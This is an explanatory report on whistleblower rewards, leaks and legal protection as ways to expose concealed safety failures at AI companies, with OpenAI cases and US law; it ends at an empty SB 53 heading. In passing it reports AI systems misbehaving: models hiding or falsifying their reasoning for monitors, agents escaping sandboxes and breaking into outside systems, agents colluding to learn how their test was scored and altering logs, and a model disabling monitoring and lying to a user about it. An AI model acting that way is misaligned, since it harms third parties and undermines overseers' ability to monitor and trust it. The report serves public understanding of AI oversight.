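# Whistleblower rewards and insider leaks as ways to expose concealed AI safety failures

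## What an AI company insider knows and what it costs to tell

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger, usually in the organisation where they work, to someone who can act on it. Some public bodies pay whistleblowers whose reports lead to a penalty, usually a percentage of the money collected. Other insiders leak, which means they pass confidential information to the press or the public without permission. Both practices are old in finance, medicine and defence. In recent years researchers, legislators and campaigners have begun to ask whether these practices could also expose safety failures at the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

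*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, notes that most information about AI developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose. In a 2024 index cited in the report, 14 large developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. An insider (a current or former employee, contractor, adviser or outside tester with non-public knowledge) may know the rest. This may include a concealed safety failure, meaning dangerous model behaviour, a security lapse or a broken safety commitment that the company knows about but has not disclosed to the people entitled to know about it or exposed to it.

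### What insiders see

Staff test a model many times before the public can use it, and the results stay inside the company unless it publishes them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the most advanced of these had hidden their reasoning or written out a misleading version of it for human monitors. Developers have had models write their reasoning step by step so that a monitor can spot a bad plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Readers cannot test the sources' account against either reply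 because the results are private.

Incident logs are another source. Companies record the actions of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by September 2026. The incidents listed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* include models bypassing guardrails, hijacking websites and escaping their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test them.

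That total needs careful interpretation because some of the runs were tests in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. Companies may also make hundreds of thousands of runs, so even a low failure rate yields a large count. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, which, by Anthropic's published figure, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in tests it could not complete any other way. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that most of the results are not public and that the sources knew of no tangible harm from most of them. Someone with access to the logs can tell a provoked escape from a spontaneous one, which nobody can do from the total alone. Even the victims of an incident may wait to learn of it. OpenAI took 84 days to notify an Australian agency of a breach by OpenAI's agents, Tom's Hardware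 reports.

Insiders also know how the company trained a model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, receiving a reward when it passes tests. More capable models get better at gaming the reward, sometimes by bypassing a safety restriction. Outsiders rarely learn how a company designs its rewards, or whether training has put pressure on the model's written reasoning, making it a worse guide to what the model is doing. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, Buck considers this general area the most important part of employees' advantage, because they know which alignment problems (departures from what the developers intended) come up in training and what the company does about them.

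An insider may also know whether the company kept its own promises. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether staff followed it. A published safety report might give test results without revealing that the company had cut testing from months to days or had tested an earlier version of the model. Insiders made these allegations about OpenAI in 2025, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up* by AIWI, an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers. AIWI compiled its cases from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

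Buck doubts that all this gives insiders a large advantage. He guesses that working at a frontier company would help a well-connected researcher like him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees learn mainly about their own company, which keeps some secrets from them, and outsiders hear rumours. But he is estimating how much general inside knowledge helps with making AI go well. Knowing about a particular failed test could add little to that and still matter a great deal to the people at risk. His estimate also assumes that companies release models soon after finishing them. He expects the gap between insiders and outsiders to widen if a leading company pulls ahead and faces less pressure to release. Mills's sources described powerful models being held back, though for a different reason.

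### Three kinds of concealed failure

What an insider can do with a discovery depends on whether the company has broken a law, and on which law.

- **Kind (a)** is a false statement to investors or customers. A company might assure shareholders that its monitoring catches misbehaving models when its own staff have found otherwise. The wrong lies in the deception, so general laws against fraud can apply without any statute on AI.
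- **Kind (b)** is a breach of a safety law, or of a framework that the law requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose duties apply from January 2026, obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. Skipping a test that the framework promises was once only a broken promise. In California it may now be an offence against the statute.
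- **Kind (c)** is dangerous conduct that breaks no law.

Reports of kind (c) may not be legally protected. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower protections cover reports of legal violations, but a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give an example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an advocacy piece. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

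Models that a company uses only internally are especially likely to fall into this category. The nuclear, aviation and chemical industries must follow strict rules for handling dangerous products before they reach the market, but Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* finds no comparably robust rules for AI systems in internal use. SB 53 now fills part of this gap by requiring developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

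The same facts can amount to different kinds of failure, depending on the company's rules and what it tells investors. Suppose staff find that a new model deceives its monitors, and the company uses it for its own research anyway. If no rule forbids that, the failure is of kind (c). If the company's SB 53 framework ruled out such use, the failure is also of kind (b), and if the company tells investors that its monitors work, it is of kind (a) as well. Listed companies tell investors much more than private ones do, so more failures could be of kind (a) now that Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq.

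### Who can receive a report

A manager or the board can usually act fastest, because they can stop a training run or postpone a release the same day. But they also control the insider's job, and they may have made the decision the insider is complaining about. Some companies have formal channels for raising concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which offers employees anonymity and protection from retaliation, and scores it 75% for speak-up culture, based on what the company has written down. The campaign post *Call on AI companies* objects that outsiders cannot judge whether such channels protect anyone unless companies publish their whistleblowing policies and the outcomes.

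A regulator can demand documents, investigate and seek a penalty, which can fund an award. It needs a law to enforce, so it is largely limited to kinds (a) and (b). In some fields a private person can also sue on the government's behalf for a share of what the suit recovers, a procedure called *qui tam*. Legislators cannot fine a company, but they can call witnesses and change the law, so they are more useful recipients for kind (c).

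Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, can check a technical claim that a regulator or reporter might not understand. But they often need the company's permission to see anything, and Bommasani and colleagues say the public should know whether the developer pays the evaluators and limits what they may disclose. It is also not always settled what an employee may tell them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

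Journalists can publish, combine many partial accounts and keep their sources' names out of print, but they cannot compel a company to hand over documents or protect anyone from dismissal. Their main power is to prompt other people to act. After Mills's November article, a member of the House of Representatives said the public should hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

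The market is an unusual recipient because nobody in it has a duty to check or respond to what they learn. Investors who learn of or suspect a failure sell their shares, and the lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, but nobody can tell from the price what went wrong. Anthropic's shares slipped below their initial offering price on the morning of the November article, but IBTimes UK offers no evidence that the article was the cause.

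Insiders often report to more than one recipient. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. The choice of recipient also affects legal protection. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content, its recipient and the insider's reasonable belief, so the same facts may be protected in a letter to a regulator but not in a message to a journalist.

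### The insider's decision

An insider who has found a failure has to weigh what telling would bring against what it would cost. In a simple model, the insider reports if

q·a·F + M > r·L

Here F is the penalty the company would pay, a is the share of it the insider would receive as an award, and q is the chance that the report leads to a penalty. Their product is the award the insider can expect on average. M is the money value the insider puts on doing right, roughly the smallest payment that would buy their silence if speaking carried neither risk nor award. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation (dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, a lawsuit or blacklisting), and L is the loss that would follow.

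As an invented example, suppose an insider would lose $2 million (L) if the company retaliated. This is close to the equity that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. If the chance of retaliation (r) is one half, the expected loss is $1 million. If the penalty is $10 million, the insider's share 20% and the chance of a penalty 5%, the expected award is $100,000, so the insider will report only if they value doing right (M) at more than $900,000. A penalty of $100 million would raise the expected award to $1 million, and any positive M would then be enough. If the penalty stayed at $10 million but the chance of retaliation were halved, M would have to exceed $400,000.

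A failure of kind (c) carries no penalty, so F is zero. The award is therefore also zero, whatever the percentage, and M alone must outweigh r·L.

Most evidence about the size of these terms comes from other industries. At least 26 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers appeared to have some moral motive, which suggests that M is often large among people who report. The sample is weak evidence about colleagues who kept quiet, because it includes only well-known whistleblowers. At least 12 of the 30 worried that nobody would act on their report, and more than half of the cases led to retaliation. Beri and Baker expect L to be unusually high in AI, where insiders may give up lucrative careers in a small and tight-knit industry.

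The model values an uncertain award, perhaps years away, at its average, but many people with a mortgage would value it at less. It also treats its terms as independent, though they probably affect one another. An insider who wants a danger stopped will place less value on reporting it to an office that never acts, so M depends partly on the recipient. Payment might also weaken the moral motive, and Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting. The inequality predicts only whether an insider will speak, and a mistaken insider can satisfy it as easily as a correct one.

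### Five views of what to do

Each of the five main positions in the debate tries to change a different part of this sum.

| View | What it proposes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Protect insiders | The law should forbid retaliation against people who report danger, and compensate those who suffer it. | Lowers r and L |
| Pay insiders | A public body should give them a share of any penalty that their report brings about. | Raises a |
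| Let insiders trade | They should be free to profit when news of a failure lowers the share price. | Adds a trading profit that needs no penalty |
| Treat leaks as a public good | Everyone gains from a leak while the leaker bears the cost, so others should support and shelter leakers. | Raises M; lowers r and L |
| Keep to authorised channels | Insiders should take concerns only to recipients whom the company or the law has approved. | Lowers r inside those channels; keeps r·L high outside them |

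A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), would put the first view into law. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and Sayidali and colleagues want to strengthen it. Beri and Baker favour combining awards with protection. They suggest a larger share than the 10–30% that the US securities regulator pays, because AI insiders have more to lose.

A trader could profit from a failure's exposure by taking a short position, which gains when the share price falls. The trader either sells borrowed shares or buys put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Because the profit comes from the price and not from a fine, trading could in principle reward the exposure of a kind (c) failure. The obstacle is insider trading law, which prohibits trading in breach of a duty on material non-public information, meaning undisclosed facts that a reasonable investor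 would consider important.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. Published knowledge of a dangerous model fits that description. Economists expect people to supply too little of such goods when they must bear the burden alone. Wiblin comes close to this view in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* when he calls for staff to object publicly and for journalists to uncover what the public has a right to know.

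Defenders of authorised channels worry about harms that the inequality omits, such as stolen trade secrets, security details in the wrong hands, and colleagues who stop confiding in one another. OpenAI appealed to the last of these concerns in defending its October dismissals. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that they could not do their work without a high degree of trust.

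## How AI safety failures came to light, and what happened to insiders who spoke

Most known cases of AI insiders speaking out concern OpenAI. That may reflect how the company behaves, but the press has also watched OpenAI more closely than its rivals, so the imbalance is only weak evidence that its rivals hide less.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 and risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI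 that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

Vox published the terms in May, about a month after he left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the clause and promised not to cancel their equity. If Altman was right, the threat kept people quiet even though OpenAI had never carried it out, because insiders consider the loss they expect when deciding whether to speak.

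In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to whistleblowers, about the company's agreements with staff. They alleged that staff had to waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, although an SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct such reports. The complaint concerned these contract terms rather than a dangerous model. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC investigates in private, so outsiders could not follow what became of the complaint.

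Former staff also described broken commitments that outsiders could hardly have checked. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he said the team had been struggling for computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's supply. OpenAI closed the team the same week, according to Transformer. That August, Kokotajlo and another former researcher, William Saunders, wrote to Californian policymakers that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in breach of its internal safety procedures, according to Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian list of insider warnings. By then GPT-4 had been public for more than a year, so the allegation came too late to affect its release.

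Most who left said much less. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained, and that he thought the others had been "individually giving up". Each departure also left one fewer person inside the company who could notice future failures.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security warnings

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, warned in a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The New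 York Times made the hack public in July 2024, more than a year after it happened.

By then OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported the dismissals in April 2024, though it wasn't clear what information was involved. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless document with three outside researchers, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. He believes OpenAI used this as a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board.

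Both sides agree that he shared a document, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether sharing it was the real reason. This is hard for outsiders to settle, because the company would have pointed to the same document whether it was enforcing its rules or looking for an excuse.

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that other staff had also raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some staff believed management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. They complained that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. Three of the five people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, which employees often modified without testing the changes. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work separate and now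 reviews the sandboxes regularly.

In August 2026 the executive in charge of product development moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources. That was more than three years after the first complaints and a month after OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The people who received the warnings had the power to act on them, but it seems to have taken the break-in to make them act.

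### A disputed dismissal in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice-president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and had told colleagues that the company's safeguards for children were too weak. OpenAI told her the reason for her dismissal was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called absolutely false. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

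The public knows of her safety concerns only because the press reported on her dismissal. The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but also with a misconduct finding against someone who happened to be a critic. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, so almost all who are dismissed will have raised concerns beforehand.

### Ignored e-mails and Jacob Coxon's resignation

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them on 29 September 2026, in an article reprinted by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings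 in its 31 August reply to questions from Representative Greg Casar. He and his colleagues complained about the omission in a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This partly supports the two employees, because it suggests that better monitoring could have caught the agents in time. But OpenAI built the monitors after it knew what the attack looked like.

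The public already knew about the attack when the e-mails came out, but the e-mails showed that executives had received a warning and chosen to prioritize speed. This matters for assigning blame, and possibly for the size of a penalty.

METR, the outside evaluator, published its investigation of the attack in late August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them had joined the break-in, apparently mainly to learn how their test was scored. The agents had also altered some of the logs they could reach, but not the conversation records that the investigators reviewed, according to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, described the report as a moment of alarm. Days later he resigned publicly, warning that some AI researchers thought their products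 had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Coxon's warning described what researchers believe and did not reveal a hidden incident. He therefore avoided the legal risk of disclosing confidential facts, but he gave regulators nothing to investigate. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported the warning and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, Portfolio reports. Dario Amodei and Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, then endorsed "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced development so that safety research can catch up. METR's findings had come out only days before Coxon resigned, so his influence can't be separated from that of the findings.

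### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) described them as two safety researchers and a programme manager.

All three had argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the subject, and Wang and leaders of several AI companies were among the co-authors. In the summer of 2026, workers at AI companies were discussing more opaque designs that would let a model think for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid them. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior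 executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, he shared a version with him that left out the company's secrets.

OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, which brought him into contact with Korbak. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. A vice-president wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

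On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article confused. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

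OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. A week later, on 8 October, the researchers published a letter to the company's board members and safety committees. They denied mishandling anything or leaking to The Information, and said they had dealt with outside groups only as their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to keep its recent promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

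OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with the recommendations but had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

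The individual accounts are more specific, but they don't fit together well:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.
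- **Wang** says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that she had asked for its removal nearly a year before. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not a problem, but did not say what was.

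OpenAI has not published what information the three mishandled or who received it. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies giving the publication anything confidential. Nobody has produced evidence of OpenAI's motive either. The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicion. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not its only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley.

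Some facts favour the researchers. OpenAI gave them no written reasons, and it dismissed its own contact for an investigation that had embarrassed it. thezvi points out that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly which act it fired him for and had looked worse as a result, which would give it a reason to say less this time. The same post quotes facts that favour OpenAI. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but happy that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI fired people merely for criticism, it could have acted sooner. Employment disputes also give a company legal reasons to keep quiet about its evidence, whichever side is right.

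OpenAI's fear of spies was reasonable too. On 13 October the US Justice Department said federal agents had arrested a Saudi national, an OpenAI engineer at the time, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

Whatever the motive for the dismissals, they may have made speaking seem riskier to other insiders. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would now be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on. This evidence is secondhand and comes from people with a grievance, but the dismissals could deter others whether or not those people were innocent. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, even cautious ones have a reason to avoid them all.

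### What followed in late 2026

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a letter can embarrass a company but, unlike a subpoena, can't compel an answer.

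California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did use subpoenas. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for penalties over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. That would be a false statement of kind (a). No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major AI company faces the same problem.

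The suit might have been the first real use of the two employees' e-mails. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes the attorney general's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Evidence of ignored warnings would support that claim.

Mills's article about unreleased models that hide their reasoning appeared eight days later. Insiders were evidently still willing to talk to a journalist after the October dismissals, but only anonymously. Portfolio notes that the article gave no comparable measurements that would let an outsider judge how much control over the models had weakened. If the dismissals made staff more wary of named or authorised conversations, the public may get more warnings of this sort, which are harder to check.

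### Who disclosed the 2026 incidents first

In the year's most serious AI safety failures, AI agents reached computer systems outside the companies. How the public learned of these failures is the strongest test of whether it needs insiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three people who help whistleblowers, lists four such incidents involving OpenAI. Anthropic and Google disclosed breaches of their own. The table shows who first reported each incident to anyone outside the company responsible.

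| Incident | First disclosure by | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Victim | Hugging Face announced the breach in July, days after it happened. OpenAI then said its agents were responsible. |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German-language wiki | Investigator | Outside investigators found it after OpenAI had kept it quiet for weeks. The press reported it on 4 September. |
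| OpenAI agents breach an Australian Medicare portal | Company | OpenAI notified the agency after 84 days. The press reported it on 23 September. |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Company | OpenAI disclosed it in late September. |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Company | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July. The breaches dated back as far as April. |
| Google's AI reaches outside systems | Company | Google disclosed it. |

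The companies were the first to disclose four of the six incidents, a victim was the first to disclose one, and outside investigators were the first to disclose one. No incident was first disclosed by an insider or the press, although the press brought some of them to a wider public. The Medicare incident could arguably be classified differently, because OpenAI told the victim and not the public.

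In this small sample, people outside the companies did not need an insider to learn that an agent had escaped. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers leaves traces there, and the owner is free to talk about them. A company that expects the victim to notice also has a reason to speak first. OpenAI disclosed two incidents itself, both after it published a framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September. Outsiders disclosed the two that became public earlier.

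The table may undercount insiders in two ways. Companies sometimes disclose a failure because they expect an insider to leak it, and the table does not record that influence. Insiders also help with authorised disclosures. Korbak had no part in breaking the news of the Hugging Face attack, but METR could not have described it in such detail without a technical contact inside OpenAI.

Insiders mattered more when a failure had no outside victim who could notice it. The exit agreements became public because a former employee refused to sign, and the claim about GPT-4 in India came from two people who had resigned. The public learned of the ignored e-mails only because The New York Times saw them. Companies sometimes disclose internal failures. OpenAI has reported two cases in which its models switched off monitoring while carrying out a task, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to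 the user about it. But outsiders usually learn of such failures only if the company or an insider is willing to tell them.

The tally can't show how often that dependence fails, because it contains only incidents that somebody disclosed. If there were 20 breaches of outside systems and only these six came out, the other 14 could be the ones that only an insider could have exposed. The count of zero insiders is consistent with insiders having nothing to add, but also with their knowing of hidden breaches and being too afraid of retaliation to report them.

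Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the complaint is accurate, even a state with subpoena power has so far been unable to learn what some OpenAI employees already know.

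## What the law protects now

OpenAI's employees could give California's attorney general information that his subpoenas have so far failed to produce. Whether the company could legally punish them for it depends on where they work, what their job is and whether the danger they know about is illegal. Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI companies, so insiders there rely on general laws, several of them passed after financial scandals, and on newer state rules. These laws differ in whom they protect, what a person may report and to whom, and what a court can do if the employer retaliates.

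### Federal protection for reports of fraud

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It protects employees of listed companies and their subsidiaries who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire or bank fraud, fraud against shareholders, or a breach of SEC rules. They can report to a supervisor, to someone in the company with the power to investigate, to a federal agency or to a member of Congress. If the company fires them, they can win back their job, lost pay and legal costs. They need to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired them anyway.

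The press is not among the permitted recipients. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about weaknesses in Boeing's financial controls.

Meta falls under the Act because it is listed, and Google DeepMind because it belongs to Alphabet. Private developers mostly fall outside it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and is more generous, since a worker can go straight to a federal court and recover double the lost pay. But it protects only people who have reported a securities violation to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected violations, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that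 he was not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank. Dodd-Frank therefore does not protect insiders until they go to the SEC, even though most employers ask workers to raise problems internally first, as half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample did.

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The OpenAI insiders who complained in 2024 alleged a similar waiver. The SEC can punish violations, but the rule covers only communications with the SEC and does not give a silenced employee a claim for damages.

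Insiders also risk a lawsuit for disclosing trade secrets, which could include a model's test results. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives them immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not protect them from being fired.

### Danger that breaks no law

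All four federal rules apply only to suspected illegality. If a private developer's model deceives its monitors and the company has told investors nothing about it, an employee has no fraud to report under Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank. For the same reason, Rule 21F-17 does not apply, and an employee who took the test results to a federal agency could not count on the trade-secret immunity.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

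Even when a company has assured investors that its monitoring works, the law protects an employee only if they reasonably believe the assurance was false in a way that matters to investors. Engineers who know the model well may never have read the company's filings, so they could know that the monitoring doesn't work without knowing that the law would protect them for reporting it.

San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, found that the federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect employees and contractors who report a safety hazard, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The AWPA would bring similar protections to AI, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

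### California's general rule

Most of the big US developers are headquartered in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. The text, as given in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers anyone with reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of a law or regulation. They may tell a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

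Two of the section's details make it well suited to cases at AI companies. It applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for safety testers. It also forbids employers from retaliating against someone they merely believe has disclosed something or may do so.

The burden of proof works much as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley. California's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that a separate section, 1102.6, governs these claims (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025). If an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of certain protected complaints, the law presumes retaliation until the employer rebuts it (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*).

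The gaps are serious for AI, though. Section 1102.5 covers violations of law, but not dangers that break no law. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice from a state university, also lists unsafe working conditions, but this refers to the health and safety of employees. The section does not cover independent contractors, whom developers often hire for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses). It also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A developer could try to describe almost any disclosure about an unreleased model as such a breach. It is uncertain how far a court would accept this for a report to the government, but the possibility alone could deter a cautious employee.

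### What SB 53 added

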